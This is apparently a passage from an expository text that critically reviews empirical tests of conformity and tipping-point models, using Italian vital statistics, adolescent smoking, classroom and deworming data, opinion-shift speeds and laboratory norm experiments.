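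In a simulation by Volpe with conformity at one eighth of the threshold, the regression overstates conformity by a factor of five in groups of 100 and a factor of two in groups of 500. The bias becomes small only at around 5,000 people per group.

The proposed remedy is to split each group at random into two parts and use the average in one to predict the average in the other. Chance deviations in the two parts are independent, so the two averages are correlated only through the group's true average. With 1,000 groups of 100, this reduces the typical error in the estimated strength of conformity from four times the true value to about 1.25 times, so even 100,000 people are too few to measure such weak conformity well.

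### Weddings, divorces and suicides in Italy

Gallo, Barra and Contucci (2008), in *Parameter evaluation of a simple mean-field model of social interaction*, fitted the choice equation to official Italian records from 2000 to 2007. They looked at whether couples married in a religious or civil ceremony, whether divorces were consensual, and whether people who died by suicide had used one particular method. They divided the country into North and South and estimated how strongly people in each region respond to their own region and to the other.

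Gallo and colleagues used four years of data at a time and treated everything except the averages as constant. Every estimate of conformity within a region was above 1, and the estimates of influence between regions were statistically close to zero. The researchers concluded that all three behaviours lie in the range where phase transitions occur.

But their method regresses $\operatorname{artanh}(m)$ on $m$ for a few years in which $m$ hardly changes. If Italians had decided independently and their tastes had drifted slightly from year to year, the regression would return the slope of artanh, $1/(1-m^2)$. The table compares this slope, calculated from the published shares, with the estimates for the last four years of each series.

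| Behaviour | Region | Average share | Estimated conformity | $1/(1-m^2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious weddings | North | 55.8% | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| Religious weddings | South | 76.1% | 1.36 | 1.37 |
| Consensual divorces | North | 81.5% | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Consensual divorces | South | 72.3% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| One method of suicide | North | 35.8% | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| One method of suicide | South | 37.7% | 1.07 | 1.06 |

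The two columns agree to within 0.01, so the estimates contain almost no information about conformity. Taken literally, the estimates would also put all six populations where the response curve has a slope of almost exactly 1. A small change in tastes could then make the existing equilibrium disappear, which is hard to reconcile with the stable shares that Gallo and colleagues emphasise.

### Smoking in American high schools

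Bisin and colleagues had much richer data from the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health, which surveyed American students in 1994–95 and asked them who their friends were. The sample contains 45 high schools with at least 400 students each. In the model, a student's choice to smoke depends on personal characteristics such as age, sex and grades, and on the shares of smokers among the student's friends and in the whole school.

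When all schools share the same parameters, the estimated influence is 0.83 for friends and 0.72 for the school, which together exceed the threshold of 1 for identical, unbiased people. When the schools are analysed separately, friends' influence is positive and statistically significant in every one. However, teenagers also choose friends who resemble them, a problem Bisin and colleagues deliberately set aside. They mention preliminary results from a companion study in which accounting for this sorting reduced the estimates only a little.

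To count equilibria, they dropped the influence of friends from the model and let the influence of age, grades and schoolmates vary from school to school. They found several equilibria in 40 of the 41 schools for which they reported results.

| School | Students | School-wide conformity | Smokers observed | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1,056 | 2.67 | 5.9% | 5.9%, 17.2%, 99.8% |
| 56 | 1,093 | 6.50 | 18.7% | 0.2%, 18.4%, 100% |
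| 72 | 899 | 0.14 | 24.4% | 24.8% |

Of the 40 schools, 35 were at the middle equilibrium, as school 56 was. If those 35 had been at their lowest equilibrium, smoking would have been 14.3 percentage points lower on average.

The middle equilibrium is a tipping point, and a population that responds to its own recent behaviour shouldn't stay there. In school 56, leaving aside differences between students, the slope of the response curve at the observed share is $6.5 \times (1 - 0.626^2)$, or about 4. If students expected one more smoker, about four more would smoke, and the school would soon move towards nobody or everybody smoking. The 35 schools are unlikely to have all been at such a point when surveyed. A more natural explanation is that the estimates of $J$ are too high.

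This is partly due to how the model distinguishes between schools. Within one school, the term $Jm$ is the same for every student, so it can't be separated from a general inclination to smoke. To separate the two, Bisin and colleagues assume that the general inclination is the same in all schools. Any other difference between schools, such as local cigarette prices, can then show up as a difference in $J$. They acknowledge that some of the estimated school-wide influence may instead reflect the area's social and economic conditions.

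The same assumption leads to strange predictions. In school 56, $Jm$ is about $-4.1$, a very strong push against smoking. For 18.7% to smoke anyway, students must like smoking so much that practically all of them would smoke if their schoolmates had no influence. Across the schools, removing social influence raises smoking by about 70 percentage points on average. In school 41, weakening it by 5% leaves a single equilibrium with 99.8% smokers. Bisin and colleagues take the rise in smoking when influence is removed as a sign that peers may restrain teenage smoking, but it could equally mean that the fitted $J$ reflects something other than social influence.

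### Boys and girls in Tennessee

Random assignment removes the problem of sorting. In 1985, the Project STAR experiment randomly assigned kindergarten pupils and teachers at 79 public schools in Tennessee to small classes, large classes, or large classes with an aide. Volpe uses data on 321 of these classes and asks whether each child scored in the top half of the state in mathematics and in reading. Because a test score isn't a choice, children in the model choose how much effort to make, and effort raises their chance of a high score.

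Shared circumstances remain, because all children in a class have the same teacher. Volpe removes them by comparing boys with girls in the same class. Let $p_b$ and $p_g$ be the expected shares of boys and girls who score in the top half. With options coded 1 and 0, which makes the conformity threshold 4 instead of 1, the logit equations for boys and girls differ by

$$\ln\frac{p_b}{1-p_b} - \ln\frac{p_g}{1-p_g} = h_b - h_g + (J_{bb} - J_{gb})\,p_b - (J_{gg} - J_{bg})\,p_g ,$$

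where $J_{gb}$ is the strength with which girls respond to boys, and so on. The teacher's effect has dropped out, provided that it is the same for both sexes. What remains shows only how much *more* boys respond to boys than girls do, and how much more girls respond to girls than boys do.

In mathematics, these differences are 4.2 and 4.1. In reading they are 5.3 and 5.2, with standard errors of about 1. Volpe concludes that children conform more to classmates of their own sex, so the indirect benefits of a programme that helps boys would go mostly to other boys. A model in which everyone influences everyone else equally cannot represent this.

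Since the method doesn't give the strengths themselves, we can't use it to tell whether a whole class could settle at either high or low achievement. We can use it to study the gap between the sexes. If the two differences both equal $d$ and half of each sex score in the top half, a small increase in the boys' expected lead raises their actual lead by $d/4$ times as much. This factor is about 1.04 for mathematics and 1.32 for reading. Taken at face value, these estimates put the gap just above its own threshold of 1, so some classes could keep a lead for boys and others a lead for girls, with the same teaching. For mathematics, the factor is so close to 1 that we can't tell from the data which side of the threshold it is on.

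A milder form of the objection to the Italian data applies here. Suppose children ignore each other, but some teachers get on better with boys and others with girls. The left side of the equation is then roughly $(p_b - p_g)/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the typical share. A regression on $p_b$ and $p_g$ would give two differences of about $1/(p(1-p))$, which is at least 4, and the estimates run from 4.1 to 5.3.

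Splitting each class at random removes chance errors, but not real influences that affect boys and girls differently. Volpe checked that the differences don't vary with recorded features of the class, such as poverty or the teacher's experience. An unrecorded influence could still affect the sexes differently, and a model with one classroom effect that is the same for both doesn't allow for that.

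### Deworming in Kenya

Volpe applies the same method to real pupils' decisions about whether to take deworming drugs. Between 1998 and 2001, a project in Busia, Kenya, offered the drugs free at 75 schools, starting in different years at randomly chosen groups of schools. Pupils could opt out, and about 75% of those eligible in 1998 and 1999 received treatment in a given year. The schools averaged more than 400 pupils, so children plausibly responded to what they expected others to do instead of counting who had taken the drug.

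The model groups pupils into girls up to 13, boys up to 13 and older boys. It leaves out older girls, who weren't eligible. In the simplest version, young girls respond to young girls more strongly than young boys do, by 8.3 (standard error 2.5), and young boys respond to young boys more strongly than young girls do, by 9.4 (standard error 2.9). When Volpe accounts for pupils' earlier treatment and attendance and for features of the school, the differences rise to 12.3 and 15.6, with standard errors of about 5.

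At an uptake of 75%, the simplest estimates imply that an expected gap between young girls and young boys grows by a factor of about 1.7 in each round. This is above the threshold, so one school could settle with higher uptake among girls and a similar school with higher uptake among boys. It remains unknown whether overall uptake could have several equilibria, again because the method gives only differences.

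Volpe argues that the result fits imitation better than free-riding. Treated children infect others less, so a pupil might skip the drug because classmates took it, but there is no obvious reason why this motive would depend on the classmates' sex. This is a fair argument against free-riding as the whole explanation, but it doesn't exclude local circumstances that affect one sex more than the other. Many pupils missed treatment because they were absent on the day, so if girls in one school stayed at home that day for a common reason, this would appear in the model as conformity among girls. Volpe controls for past attendance, which captures lasting habits but not absences specific to that day.

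The size of the estimates doesn't settle the matter either, because differences in circumstances between girls and boys would produce values around $1/(p(1-p))$ even without conformity. That is 5.3 at 75% uptake and 11 at 90%. In line with this, the two young groups hardly differ in their estimated response to the older boys (0.07, standard error 0.71).

### How fast opinions change

Michard and Bouchaud, in *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, tested the random-field model without estimating individual choices at all. They used its prediction about the speed of change. Suppose people have fixed tastes and an outside influence $F$, such as falling prices, slowly pushes everyone towards one option. Let $\delta$ be how far conformity is below the threshold, and let $m$ now measure the distance of the average choice from its value where change is fastest. Near that point,

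$$F - F_c \approx a\,\delta\, m + b\,m^3,\qquad \frac{dm}{dF} \approx \frac{1}{a\,\delta + 3b\,m^2},$$

where $F_c$ is the outside influence at the fastest point, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the distribution of tastes.

The peak speed is proportional to $1/\delta$. The speed stays high while $m$ is at most of order $\sqrt\delta$, which corresponds to a range of $F$ of order $\delta^{3/2}$. If $F rises steadily, the peak speed is therefore proportional to the duration of the rapid change to the power $-2/3$, so halving the duration multiplies the peak speed by about 1.6. Without conformity, halving the duration of a change of a given total size doubles its speed, so the exponent is $-1$.

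They rescaled the birth and phone series so that each had the same total change, then measured the height and width of the peak in three kinds of data.

| Data | Cases | Exponent | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling birth rates, 1950–2000 | 12 European countries | 0.71 | 0.11 |
| Mobile phones in use, 1994–2003 | 5 European countries | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| End of applause | 17 recordings from one Paris concert studio | 0.64 | 0.07 |

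The study's abstract swaps the first two exponents, but both are close to 2/3. Germany had the sharpest peak for births and for phones, while Portugal's birth rate fell much more gradually. Michard and Bouchaud also tried crime rates in American states, but these rose in nearly the same way everywhere, so there were no differences to compare.

All three exponents are well below 1 if the quoted errors are right. Those errors come from a straight-line fit that ignores measurement errors in the widths, which Michard and Bouchaud put at around 20%. Errors in the widths flatten the line if they are independent of errors in the heights. They alone would reduce an exponent of 1 to about 0.7 if the true widths typically differed by only 30%, or to about 0.9 if they differed by a factor of two. The countries varied considerably, so measurement error probably accounts for part of the departure from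 1 but not all of it.

Some rival explanations fail the test because they give an exponent of 1. If people adopt phones after hearing about them from owners, the number of owners follows a logistic curve, whose peak speed is inversely proportional to its duration. The exponent would also be 1 if countries differed only in how fast prices fall.

An uneven outside influence is harder to exclude. The total change is the same in every rescaled series, so an exponent below 1 means that the sharper peaks contain a smaller share of it. A short burst on top of a slow trend has this shape, and a change in the law or a price cut could cause the burst. For births, part of the peak may reflect timing, because the annual birth rate falls for a while when women postpone having children, even if they eventually have as many. Michard and Bouchaud note that a phone becomes more useful as more people own one,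 which gives the same equation as conformity without a wish to fit in.

The applause data are the best of the three, because the recordings come from the same room and two audiences of about 1,000 people. A person's private type is how long they would clap alone, and hearing others clap makes them clap longer. Some applause died out over more than ten seconds. Two endings lasted less than a second, too short to measure given the echo in the room, so Michard and Bouchaud left them out of the fit. They interpret these two endings as collapses that happen above the threshold. The births and phones changed smoothly, so they appear to lie below it.

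An abrupt ending could also have an outside cause that everyone notices at the same moment, such as a performer starting to speak or the lights coming on. Michard and Bouchaud call for a larger set of recordings under controlled conditions. Until someone collects one, the three exponents are suggestive more because they agree with one another than because any one of them is precise.

### Tipping in the laboratory

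In an experiment, researchers set the payoffs, so they know both the private types and the reward for conformity. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) used this to test a threshold model, in which a person's willingness to break with a norm depends on how many others have already done so. Participants repeatedly chose between two colours. They did better by choosing the same colour as others, but each also preferred one of the two, and these preferences gradually shifted.

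A norm can outlast the preferences behind it because nobody gains by switching alone. Solar heating could stay rare for the same reason, even after it became worthwhile for everyone. In a noise-free model of an office where nobody wears a tie and $J = 1$, the first person puts one on only when their own taste for ties exceeds 1.

The model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 96% of the experimental societies. This is much stronger evidence than any of the field studies provide, because sorting and shared circumstances can't explain it. But it confirms only that people react to known incentives roughly as the model assumes, since the experimenters set the strength of conformity and so decided which societies were above the threshold.

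In one version, participants set the penalty for not conforming themselves, and Andreoni and colleagues found that they set it too high, which kept harmful norms in place. A larger $J$ has the same effect in the model, since preferences have to change more before anyone switches. The first people to break with the norm tended to tolerate risk better and dislike conformity more than others. A threshold model can account for this by giving people different thresholds, but then a group's average preference isn't enough to predict when it will tip.

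Laboratory studies of this kind have found that a subgroup of 25% to 35% can establish a new norm. In the noise-free office with $J = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a unanimous norm collapses once about 35% abandon it, the top of that range. This agreement depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$, since the threshold is 45% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 20% at $\varepsilon = 0.6$. A tipping share from one experiment may therefore not hold for a group with different tastes.
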